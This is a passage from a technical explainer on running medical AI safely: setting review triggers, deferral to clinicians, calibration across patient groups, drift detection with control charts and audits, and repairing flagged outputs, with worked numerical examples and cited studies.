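*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds this second rate by the target plus an extra term, which depends on how far the trigger moves in the ranked list of past outputs when one is removed. For a service that releases nearly everything, with a target of 1%, 999 past outputs and an expected largest move of five places, the extra term would be about one percentage point, raising the limit to about 2%. With 9,999 past outputs, the extra term would be about 0.1 points. The expected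 move tends to be small when the confidence score ranks outputs well, so a better score allows a tighter limit as well as fewer reviews.

### Fitting the trigger to the reviewers available

The simplest method is to rank the day's outputs from most to least suspect and review as many as the staff can handle, starting at the top. It doesn't need calibrated scores, because only the order matters. The cost rule can still help check whether the number of reviewers is sensible. If the last output they reach has a 10% chance of being wrong, reviewing another like it would save £42 at the costs used above. If the chance is only 1%, another review would lose about £32, and the staff's time would be better spent on other work.

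A fixed trigger can also overload the reviewers. The hypothetical service described earlier flags 650 of its 10,000 daily outputs. Seven reviewers who can each check 100 outputs a day would be busy 93% of the time. If drift doubled the errors and flags rose to 800, the backlog would grow by 100 cases a day.

Delays become long well before that point. Singh and colleagues model review as a queue in which cases arrive at random and take varying times. In the simplest version, with one reviewer, the average wait is four times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time.

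Raising the threshold for a flag to clear the review queue lets more errors through just when there are more to catch. A daily quota does the same automatically, and it also hides the drift because the number of flags never changes. A hospital that uses a quota should therefore track the chance of error for the last output reviewed each day.

### Learning when the human does better

The cost rule uses average figures for the reviewer, but reviewers find some cases harder than others. *Learning to defer* estimates the model's chance of error, p, and the reviewer's, h, on each case. Review is worthwhile when p − h is greater than c/L.

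| Case | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Difference | Decision when c/L = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan of a rare disease | 10% | 2% | 8 points | Send to the reviewer |
| Faint early sign of a common disease | 10% | 15% | −5 points | Keep the model's answer |

A confidence trigger would treat these two cases alike. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes ordinary abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost. Mao also recounts an argument that a confidence threshold is generally not the best rule unless the model is the best possible predictor. With several experts, the router has to compare all their expected costs, and Montreuil and colleagues have it also choose what information each expert receives. An extra test result is worth buying if it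 lowers that expert's expected error cost by more than the price of the test.

Training data is hard to collect because standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case. A hospital might have to ask each of its radiologists to read thousands of old scans. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) use software that chooses at most one expert to ask about each case. They report the same accuracy as the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the queries. The method still needs the right answer for every training case.

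CoDoC, an early medical example, learns when to rely on an AI reading of a medical image and when to defer to clinicians. In a large set of UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, compared with the usual system, in which two people read each scan and a further step settles disagreements. But Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, calls the medical settings hypothetical. The researchers calculated the result from existing records, so it does not show what would happen if radiologists received only the cases the software chose for them.

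### Testing deferral against its cost

Singh and colleagues tested cost-sensitive deferral on 15 public datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. Their system lists which answers, "yes" or "no", it cannot rule out. It releases the answer if exactly one remains, and a person decides if both or neither remain.

At a review cost of 0.5, they report an average cost of 0.313 per case for the deferral system, compared with 0.510 for a cost-based yes-or-no threshold without review, which would be a saving of 39%. However, a table in the same paper gives 0.340 for the threshold and 0.021 for the deferral system, which sends 71.9% of cases to review. Those reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, so the 0.021 must exclude them. Including them raises the deferral system's cost to 0.38, which is more than the threshold's 0.340.

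On the table's figures, deferral saves money only if a review costs less than (0.340 − 0.021) / 0.719, or about 0.44. Elsewhere the paper reports break-even costs from 0.82 to 4.35, depending on how expensive a missed case is, so the size of the saving is uncertain. An operator can still find the most that a review is worth by dividing the drop in error costs by the share of cases reviewed. That figure has to allow for reviewers' mistakes, and Singh and colleagues found that the saving disappeared when reviewers were wrong about 18% of the time.

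### Judging the person and the model together

A hospital that chooses between two AI systems needs to know how well each performs together with its reviewers. READY, the evaluation method that Chatrath and colleagues tested on audits of patient records, calculates this as:

reliability = share released × accuracy of released outputs + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

The team ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence trigger for each system, then tested that trigger, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the results gave 95% confidence that at least 76% of the final audits would be right. The table gives four of the results.

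| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower 95% bound | Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy on its own but failed because its trigger left too few cases for review and its estimate was barely above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported only five confidence levels, none of which gave a usable trigger without sending every case to review, and it qualified only because the reviewers performed well.

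The choice of trigger also needed a safety margin. When the team chose triggers by aiming for exactly each target on the first half of the cases, only 46% of the triggers met their targets on the second half. Aiming five percentage points higher raised that to 95%.

These results depend on reviewers being right 90% of the time, which the team assumed but did not measure. Flagged cases are probably harder than average, so the real figure could be lower. If reviewer accuracy fell below 80.5%, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify. The combined figure also hides the error rate among outputs that nobody reviews. The table implies that about 16% of the audits Claude Sonnet 5 released were wrong, and about 22% of those GPT-5.4 released. A hospital that acts on each audit separately should set a limit on that error rate too.

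### Unequal errors between patient groups

A trigger that works on average can fail one group of patients. Suppose a model assigns a 3% chance of error to each of 10,000 outputs, 9,000 for patients in group A and 1,000 for patients in group B.

| Group | Outputs | Wrong | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| B | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Both | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, and 3% is below the 4.9% trigger, so the system releases every output. Group B accounts for a tenth of the outputs but 40% of the missed errors. If the hospital calibrated the model separately for each group, the cost rule would flag every output from group B.

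Separate calibration does not always remove the difference. Suppose every output for group C has a 4% chance of being wrong, while half of group D's outputs have no chance of error and half have an 8% chance. Both groups have an average error rate of 4%, and every probability is correct. With a trigger of 4.9%, the system releases all of group C's errors and flags all of group D's. The rule still gives the lowest total cost, because reviewing one of group C's outputs would cost about £47 and releasing it costs £40. A hospital that wants to protect the groups more equally would have to pay the extra £7 for each of group C's outputs it reviews.

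Singh and colleagues measured a related effect for rare outcomes, such as frauds or equipment failures. They set a single threshold so that the list of possible answers would include the right one in 90% of all cases. It did so for only 30.5% of rare cases, because common cases dominated the average. On the truck data, where 1.7% of records were failures, the figure fell below 1% for some models. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome raised the average to 92.2%, but also raised the share of cases needing review from 12.5% to 38.3%. The team studied outcomes and left demographic groups to future work, but averaging can hide a small patient group in the same way.

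Setting a separate trigger for each group requires enough cases from each. With conformal risk control, a 1% limit requires at least 99 past outputs with known answers per group, and with only 99, the trigger must catch every error among them. Dividing patients by age, sex and disease can quickly leave groups smaller than that. A hospital can combine similar small groups, or review every output for a small group until it has enough outputs with known answers.

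## Finding faults that no single output reveals

A trigger checks one output at a time, so it can miss a fault that changes every output slightly. Suppose a blood analyser starts reading lactate 0.2 mmol/L too high. In the invented model that estimates risk from heart rate and lactate, this raises every patient's log-odds by 0.1, which moves a risk of 0.50 to about 0.525. Noise alone can change a stable patient's log-odds by 0.43, so the delta check passes the new scores, and the lactate values all look plausible. But patients who were just below the alarm level will now set it off.

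An average over many patients can reveal a fault that no single result shows. If patients' lactate values have a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.2 is easy to overlook in one person. The average of 100 patients has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the same shift moves it by four standard deviations.

New equipment can do the same to images. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. In tests, the model performed worse on images from a different manufacturer's machines. Changes in record-keeping can also cause a shift. If a hospital starts recording mild kidney disease under a code that used to mean severe disease, a model that uses the code will overestimate the risk for all those patients, although each record looks normal.

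### What to track when the right answers are late

Comparing outputs with what later happened to the patients can reveal faults that no single output shows, but this can take too long. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) modelled a mental-health classifier whose positive predictions fell from 78% correct to below 70%. A monitor that received the true answers immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the answers arrived a week late, the alarm came several steps later. When they arrived a month late, the monitor raised no alarm during the simulation, which covered about 33 days. Real mental-health outcomes can take months or years to become known.

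Until the answers arrive, a hospital can only track indirect measures.

| Measure | A fault it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average and spread of each input | A new test kit gives higher readings | The model may hardly use that input |
| Average output | A biased input raises every risk score | The patients may really be sicker |
| Flag rate | More cases are unfamiliar or uncertain | Confident errors do not raise it |
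| Agreement with a second model | An update damages one of the models | Both models may make the same error |
| Number of outputs | Images stop reaching the model | A steady count is compatible with any error rate |

The last and simplest measure, how often an algorithm runs, has revealed real faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, staff had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer system had cut the connection.

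Agreement between the model and its users is harder to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) had readers at two NHS trusts accept or reject AI findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The AI products had not changed, and the team suspects growing automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer. A hospital that measured only agreement could mistake the rise for an improvement in the AI.

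### Control charts and moving averages

A *control chart* plots a measure over time and marks limits above and below its usual value. The invented service flags 650 of its 10,000 outputs on an average day. If each output independently has a 6.5% chance of being flagged, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(10,000 × 0.065 × 0.935), or about 25. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average, or about 576 and 724 flags. Chance alone would put the count outside these limits about once a year.

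If drift doubled the daily errors to 400, flags would rise to 800 and cross the upper limit of 724 on the first day. A rise from 200 errors to 250 would take two weeks to detect on average, because flags would average 688 and exceed the limit on only about 7% of days. Until then, the service would release about ten more errors a day.

Averaging several days makes a small, lasting change easier to detect. A *moving average* over seven days drops the oldest day whenever it adds a new one. An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) keeps every day but gives old ones less weight:

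new average = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × previous average

With λ = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's about 13%. The table compares the methods, each with a limit three standard deviations above 650. The results for the two averages apply if the daily counts stay exactly at their new level.

| Method | Upper limit | Days to an alarm, 250 errors | Days to an alarm, 400 errors |
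|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count | 724 | About 14 | 1 |
| Seven-day moving average | 678 | 6 | 2 |
| EWMA with λ = 0.2 | 675 | 5 | 1 |

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence case by case. Luis and colleagues used one for each finding the AI could report, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect when the odds of a positive result doubled or halved. For a finding normally reported on 10% of X-rays, the chart for doubling adds about 0.60 for each positive result and subtracts about 0.10 for each negative one. These amounts reflect how much more or less likely each result is at double the odds than at the normal odds. At the normal rate the total tends to fall, though in the standard version it can't go below zero. If the odds double, the total tends to climb until it crosses the limit.

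The team chose limits that gave each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. A product that reports 20 findings would need 40 such charts, so a hospital would expect about two false alarms over the same period even if nothing changes.

### Why real flags need a wider limit

The limit of 724 is correct only if flags are independent, but real flags tend to cluster. One faulty monitor can affect a patient's score every hour, and one badly handled box of blood tubes can affect a whole ward. Busy periods also produce clusters. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found that 16.5% of the alarms from a model that warns of deterioration in a Swiss intensive-care unit came within an hour of admission. A day with many admissions will therefore have more alarms even if the model works as before.

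If the invented service's flags came in groups of four, the standard deviation of the daily count would double to about 49. A limit of 724 would then give a false alarm about two days a month. The correct three-sigma limit would be about 798, but it would make a real rise in errors harder to detect. If errors doubled and flags averaged 800, the count would exceed the limit on only about half of days, instead of almost all of them.

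Outbreak monitoring has the same difficulty, because infections also cluster. *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks* tested three standard charts on real case data and found false alarms on 12% to 42% of days without an outbreak. The chart with the fewest false alarms, an EWMA, detected only 42% of outbreak days.

An operator should calculate the standard deviation from the service's past daily counts, and compare Mondays with Mondays if weekends are quieter. These counts must come from a period when the service was working properly, or an old fault will fall within the limits.

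### Faults added to laboratory results

Laboratories have long done this kind of monitoring. Some run their control samples only once a day, according to *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method*. Between those runs, they can monitor patients' results, an idea that *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* traces to Hoffmann and Waid in 1965.

Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, applied it to flag rates at a Turkish hospital that releases about 1,400 creatinine results a day. A result fails the delta check there if it differs from the patient's previous one by more than 19%. An analyser error of 15% is not enough to fail the check on its own, but a natural change of a few per cent in the same direction would then be enough. Given the hospital's figures for ordinary variation, about three in ten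 stable patients would fail in the direction of the error, compared with fewer than one in 100 normally.

The software scores each result +1 if it fails the check upwards, −1 if it fails downwards and 0 if it passes. It then averages the scores of the last 20 patients with an earlier result. An alarm sounds if the average is above +35% or below −30% three times in a row. The team added a 15% error to 55 batches of real results, first upwards and then downwards.

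| Result | Error upwards | Error downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Batches in which the software missed the error | 4 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| Median patients affected before the alarm | 34 | 29 |
| Median time to the alarm | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average time to the alarm | 41 minutes | 63 minutes |

The software also raised an alarm in eight of the 55 batches without any added error. All the batches came from a single week, so the laboratory would have had more than one false alarm a day. The team tuned the limits on the same week's data, so performance in another week could be worse. Even without an added error, 17% of results failed the delta check, but the formula for stable patients predicts about 1%. Limits based on the formula alone would have been far too narrow.

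Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues report much better figures for six thyroid and blood-clotting tests in *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework* (2026). With EWMA, the median delay was between zero and seven patients, and the false-alarm rate was below 0.2% of results. They tuned the method on 3,500 results per test and checked it on another 3,500. However, the errors they added ranged from 10% to 90%, and the largest of these would be easy to notice without a sensitive chart. They also dated each alarm from the first of the five consecutive results needed to raise it, so a delay of "zero patients" means that the alarm sounded at the fifth result.

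### How many cases a drift detector needs

A common way to monitor a model's inputs is the *population stability index*. Software divides the old values of an input into bins, usually ten with equal numbers of cases, and finds the share of new values in each. The index is:

sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The population stability index measures how much the share of cases in each bin has shifted from a reference set. A bin that grows from 10% to 20% of cases adds 0.07 to the index, and a common alarm level is 0.2. Small batches can reach this level by chance. With ten bins and 50 new cases, random variation alone gives an average index of about 0.18.

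*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by drawing a random batch every day for 30 days from unchanged income data with 14 inputs.

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size. The paper's detailed tables give identical counts with and without a stricter threshold meant to account for testing many inputs, so Singh's conclusion that this threshold substantially reduced false alarms needs checking.

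*AEGIS*, a system for supervising medical AI after release, combined Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 inputs to compare batches from its home hospital with batches from another. At its lower alarm level, it gave no false alarms on home batches and detected every batch from the other hospital once batches had at least 500 patients. A department that sees 25 patients a day would need 20 days to collect that many.

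### Why drift and accuracy can come apart

A monitor can detect a change in a model even when the model has not become worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this with two chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the models' internal features in a direction that the final calculation ignores, so every output stayed the same apart from tiny rounding differences. A monitor on the features detected all six of these harmless changes, while a monitor on the outputs detected none.

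The team then changed the images in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise, and compared batches of 200. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. On unchanged images, each gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests. Many of the detected changes did some harm, but in 22 of the 60 tests the models' probabilities became better calibrated. Both models performed below the team's quality standard on this set of X-rays. The experiment with harmless changes gave the same result in two better models, so poor model performance is not a good explanation for that result.

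Noori and colleagues describe a model for predicting hospital admission at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider. One of the model's 48 inputs is the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for this enzyme, and the input monitor correctly detected the change around the middle of the year. The change did little harm because the model gave this input little weight. In a later simulation, it would have shifted the risk score by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients after 18 months.

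*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector monitored a neural network's outputs over a moving 14-day window and didn't need to know which patients had died. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but it did find shifts when doctors at another hospital changed how often they ordered two other blood tests.

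After those changes, the model also got worse at predicting which patients with respiratory disease would die. The chance that it gave a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived fell by about 12 percentage points. A hospital that checks only for changes in test values would miss this kind of fault, so it should also count how often doctors order each test.

The length of the window matters too. The detector found no shift across the COVID-19 period as a whole but did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. The study used a 5% significance level, so running the test daily for the 18 months of the main simulation would give about 27 false-alarm days even if nothing changed.

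Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines existed, which would greatly overestimate the risk after vaccination. If the model has no input for vaccination, a vaccinated patient gets the same score as an unvaccinated patient with the same age and X-ray. When only the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes, the inputs and outputs look the same as before, so a monitor that uses only them can't detect the change. A second model given the same inputs can't detect it either, so the hospital needs to check predictions against patients' actual outcomes.

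### Auditing outputs without a flag

In a random audit, staff sample outputs that were released without a flag and establish the right answer for each. This is the only direct measure of missed errors. According to Fang and colleagues, most monitoring of radiology AI still consists of looking back at small numbers of hand-labelled cases.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n audited outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 outputs and an error rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%, so a clean audit of 300 outputs is compatible with an error rate of about 1%. After a clean audit, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

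The invented service has missed errors in 0.43% of its released outputs. Reviewers would need to audit about 700 of these outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they recognise only 80% of the errors they look at, the number rises to about 875.

Detecting a change takes even more audits. If drift doubles the daily errors, the missed-error rate rises to about 0.87%, and 700 audits would contain six errors on average instead of three. Because the likely counts overlap a lot, an alarm set at seven or more errors would catch the doubling only about 40% of the time. It would also go off by chance in about 3% of 700-audit samples taken without drift. With 2,100 audits and an alarm at 15 or more errors, the service would catch the doubling about 80% of the time, with a similar false-alarm rate. Its seven reviewers have time for 50 audits a day after handling that day's flags,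 so 700 audits take two weeks and 2,100 take six.

A chart of the flag count can catch the doubling in a day, but it can't measure missed errors. An audit measures those directly but takes longer.

Noori and colleagues warn that keeping records only of risky cases can leave out low-risk ones that would reveal slow failures, which is a reason to audit more than the most suspect outputs. A hospital can still check suspect outputs more often, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the error rate. Suppose 1,350 of the service's released outputs have scores just short of the trigger and contain 30 of the 40 missed errors. Auditing 350 of these and 350 of the other 8,000 would find about eight errors, a rate of 1.2%, which is nearly three times the true rate. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's real size brings the estimate back to 0.43%.

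An audit also needs the right answer, which may not be known yet for a prediction of death or readmission. For a scan or an injury code, a second reader can give an answer immediately, preferably before seeing the model's output, so that automation bias does not lead them to miss the error.

### Investigating, tightening the trigger or withdrawing the model

Staff should respond to most alarms by investigating first, because the cause is often outside the model. They can run stored test patients through the software, compare analysers with one another, and list what changed around the date of the shift. Badea and colleagues suggest that an alarm based on internal features justifies checking the equipment and data, while one tied to worse predictions supports human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version.

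Investigators need records that go back to when a fault began. Luis and colleagues studied two trusts but have no input and output monitoring results for one of them, because the platform kept the raw data for only 30 days and the team tried to extract them later. That limit would also have been too short at Clalit, which took more than 30 days to detect its new test kit.

Tightening the trigger makes sense if the score still separates wrong outputs from right ones. Auditors can test this by checking released outputs just short of the trigger. Assuming the same costs and reviewer that gave the earlier 4.9% trigger, flagging these outputs is worthwhile if more than 4.9% of them are wrong. If a biased analyser has spread errors evenly across all scores, at a rate of 0.87%, reviewing another 1,000 outputs would cost £20,000 and find at most nine errors, worth about £9,000, so the money would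 be better spent on fixing the analyser.

Operators should withdraw a model when it and its flags do worse than the *fallback*, a simpler method or safe action that can take over. A hospital should set its limit on missed errors before a problem arises. If it allows them in 1% of released outputs, finding 13 in a random audit of 700 would be good evidence of a breach, because a service exactly at the limit would produce 13 or more less than 3% of the time. When a suspected fault could kill patients, the hospital should suspend the model before counting errors.

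| What staff find | Response |
|---|---|
| An input has shifted, but outputs and audits are steady | Investigate while the model keeps running |
| Errors have risen, and many are just short of the trigger | Tighten the trigger and add reviewers |
| Errors have risen at every score | Find the cause; use the fallback if the rate is above the limit |
| Serious harm is possible and the cause is unknown | Suspend the model and use the fallback |

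Hospitals sometimes withdraw models. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the change in patients. When the two algorithms at the Mayo Clinic stopped running, staff ran the MRI algorithm on request until they had repaired the routing. They retired the other, which outlined the prostate for radiotherapy, because a working alternative already existed.

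None of these responses corrects outputs already sent out, so staff also have to estimate when the fault began and recheck the cases since then. If a laboratory catches a creatinine error after 34 patients, it can repeat the tests the same day. The hospital may have to start with the patients whose treatment depended on the output if the fault took months to detect.

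## Repairing a flagged output automatically

Software can handle some flagged outputs itself by correcting an input, the output or the model. The table lists the main repairs, starting with those that change the system least. Measuring an input again doesn't change the system, while retraining the model can change every later output.

| Repair | Fault it suits | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
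| Measure again | A noisy reading, a typing slip or a loose sensor | Compare the two readings and take a third if they disagree |
| Replace a faulty input with a reconstructed one | One failed sensor while related sensors still work | Hide good readings and see how closely the software reconstructs them |
| Ask a second model | An error that other information could reveal | Count fixed and spoiled outputs on past flagged cases |
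| Use a fallback | A missing input, or a kind of case the main model handles badly | Measure the fallback's error rate on flagged cases |
| Revise the output | An output that breaks a stated rule | Apply the rule again to the revised output |
| Adapt or retrain the model | Drift that affects many cases | Test the new model on recent cases with known answers before using it |

### When a repair does more harm than good

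Any of these repairs can turn a right output into a wrong one. The invented service flags 650 outputs a day, of which 160 are wrong and 490 are right. If a repair fixes 70% of the wrong ones, it removes 112 errors. If it also spoils more than 112 of the right ones, or about 23%, the service would do better to release the flagged outputs unchanged. The general rule is:

highest tolerable spoiling rate = share of wrong outputs fixed × (number wrong / number right)

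*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to analyse how language models revise their own answers. The break-even point depends heavily on which outputs the repair is applied to, as the table shows for a repair that fixes 70% of errors.

| Outputs repaired | Wrong | Right | Highest tolerable spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 160 | 490 | 23% |
| Flagged outputs after the model improves to 100 errors a day | 80 | 495 | 11% |
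| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 | 1.4% |

A repair that helps at first can therefore become harmful when the main model improves, even if the repair itself stays the same.

A repair should also do better than human review, the usual alternative. Suppose, as before, that each wrong release costs £1,000 and each review £20, and that reviewers miss 20% of errors and spoil 2% of right outputs. Reviewing all 650 flagged outputs, 490 of which are right, then costs about £55,000 a day, including the cost of the errors that remain. A free repair that fixes 70% of the wrong outputs and spoils 10% of the right ones leaves 97 errors, which cost £97,000 a day. To cost less than review at the same fix rate, it would have to spoil fewer than seven of the right outputs.

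Combining the two can work better than either alone if the hospital has a *verifier*, a check separate from the model that tests whether an output meets a stated requirement. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of the outputs that are still wrong after the repair, rejects 5% of the right ones, and sends everything it rejects to reviewers. The reviewers would then see about 115 cases a day instead of 650, and the total cost would fall to about £30,000. This assumes that the verifier catches the repair's own mistakes as well as it catches other errors, which is unsafe to assume if the software keeps changing an output until it passes the verifier.

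### Measuring again

A second reading can correct random noise or a typing slip. When a blood sample is contaminated, a second reading helps only if somebody draws new blood, because the analyser would otherwise measure the same contamination again.

The rule for combining the readings also matters. Suppose the software repeats a measurement only after an alarm, then cancels the alarm if the second score is below the alarm level. This removes false alarms, but it also misses more sick patients. With ordinary measurement noise, a patient whose true risk is exactly at the alarm level has a 50% chance of being flagged with one score, but only a 25% chance under this rule. For a patient with a true risk of 0.60, the chance falls from about 90% to 82%.

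Averaging the two log-odds scores reduces the loss. The patient exactly at the alarm level then has a 37.5% chance of triggering an alarm. If the software also repeats scores equally far below the level, the chance returns to 50%.

### Reconstructing a faulty input

When a new measurement would take too long, software can estimate the faulty value from the other inputs. One tool for this is an *autoassociative network*, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. Its middle layer holds fewer numbers than the input, so the network cannot simply copy every reading across and has to learn how the readings usually vary together. A repair takes four steps:

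1. The developer trains the network on sound records, hiding or corrupting some readings and keeping their correct values as the target.
2. In use, the software compares each reading with the network's reconstruction. A large gap suggests a fault.
3. It removes the suspect reading and estimates it from the others.
4. The main model runs on the repaired record, which carries a mark beside the estimated value.

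The second step can pick out the wrong sensor, because the faulty reading also enters the network and distorts the reconstruction of the others. A safer method is to hide each reading in turn and look for the one whose removal makes the rest agree. This requires several related inputs, because if there are only two and they disagree, there is no way to tell from the record which is wrong.

A simple formula can stand in for the network in the earlier example, where patients had an average heart rate of 90 and an average lactate of 2.0 mmol/L. With the same standard deviations and correlation, the best straight-line estimate is:

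estimated lactate = 2.0 + 0.02 × (heart rate − 90)

Two patients each have a heart rate of 100, so the estimate for both is 2.2. Both records are missing a decimal point.

| True lactate | Lactate entered | Risk from the entered value | Risk after reconstruction | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20 | 0.9999 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4.0 | 40 | Above 0.9999 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The repair works well for the first patient. The second patient's score should set off the alarm at 0.55, but the reconstructed value pulls it below that threshold. The absurd value of 40 would at least have made somebody look at the record, but after the repair the score looks normal.

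The estimate's typical error is 0.4 mmol/L, twice the analyser's, and errors are largest for patients whose lactate is unusual for their heart rate. Doctors order the test partly to find these patients. Before relying on reconstruction, a hospital should hide known lactate results in past records, reconstruct them, count how many alarm decisions change, and report the count separately for patients with high lactate.

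Reconstruction is much safer when two sensors measure nearly the same thing. A bedside monitor can get heart rate from chest electrodes and from a finger clip, so if an electrode comes loose, the clip's reading is usually a good substitute.

### Asking a second model about sepsis

A second model is most likely to correct the first if it has different information. COMPOSER, the sepsis model described earlier, uses measurements and other structured data but not clinicians' notes. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to read those notes.

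The system rechecks only patients with a COMPOSER risk score between 0.5 and 0.75. Above that range the alarm sounds as before, and below it there is no alarm. For scores in the range, the language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Separate calculators use those signs to rank the possible diagnoses. The alarm sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

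These middle scores are separate from the cases that COMPOSER labels indeterminate, so the study does not show whether a language model could help with the indeterminate cases.

The team tested the system on records of 1,746 emergency visits from late 2023, then ran it live for 754 visits in May and June 2024.

| System | Septic patients caught | Share of alarms that were correct | False alarms per patient-hour |
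|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, past records | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| With the second look, past records | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| COMPOSER alone, live | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| With the second look, live | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

Based on the past records, a 20-bed unit would go from one false alarm about every 80 minutes to one about every six hours. COMPOSER alone used a different trigger setting (0.6), but the systems caught nearly the same share of septic patients, so comparing their false alarms is reasonable.

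Equal shares can still include different patients. The second look could cancel alarms for scores between 0.6 and 0.75 and add alarms for scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so some septic patients may have lost an alarm while others gained one. A hospital should count both groups before adopting such a system.

When the language model had to identify sepsis from the notes alone, without COMPOSER's score, it caught only 34.4% of septic patients. Having the model rank alternative diagnoses also made more of its alarms correct. On past records, 52.9% of alarms were correct in the version that did this, compared with 31.9% in a version that used the notes only to judge how likely sepsis was.

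Two of the study's researchers also reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Such alarms may be useful to a doctor even though the patient did not have sepsis. Independent reviewers who did not know which patients had set off an alarm would have given stronger evidence.

### Using a fallback

If the lactate result is too old, the fallback for the hypothetical risk model could be a simpler model that uses only heart rate, or a new blood test.

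The hospital should test the fallback on flagged cases, because its error rate across all patients can be misleading. A simple model that is wrong for 5% of all patients might be wrong for 30% of flagged ones, since flags tend to pick out difficult cases. About 25% of the invented service's flagged outputs are wrong, so replacing all of them with this fallback's outputs would add errors.

### Asking a language model to correct itself

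The simplest way to repair a written answer with a language model is to ask the model that wrote it to check and revise it. The model must detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and correct it.

An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that models could improve an answer when given reliable feedback but had difficulty producing that feedback themselves.

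*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured some of these abilities separately in three older models. Each model attempted 500 school mathematics problems, and Li then tested it on the ones it got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint about the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
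| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

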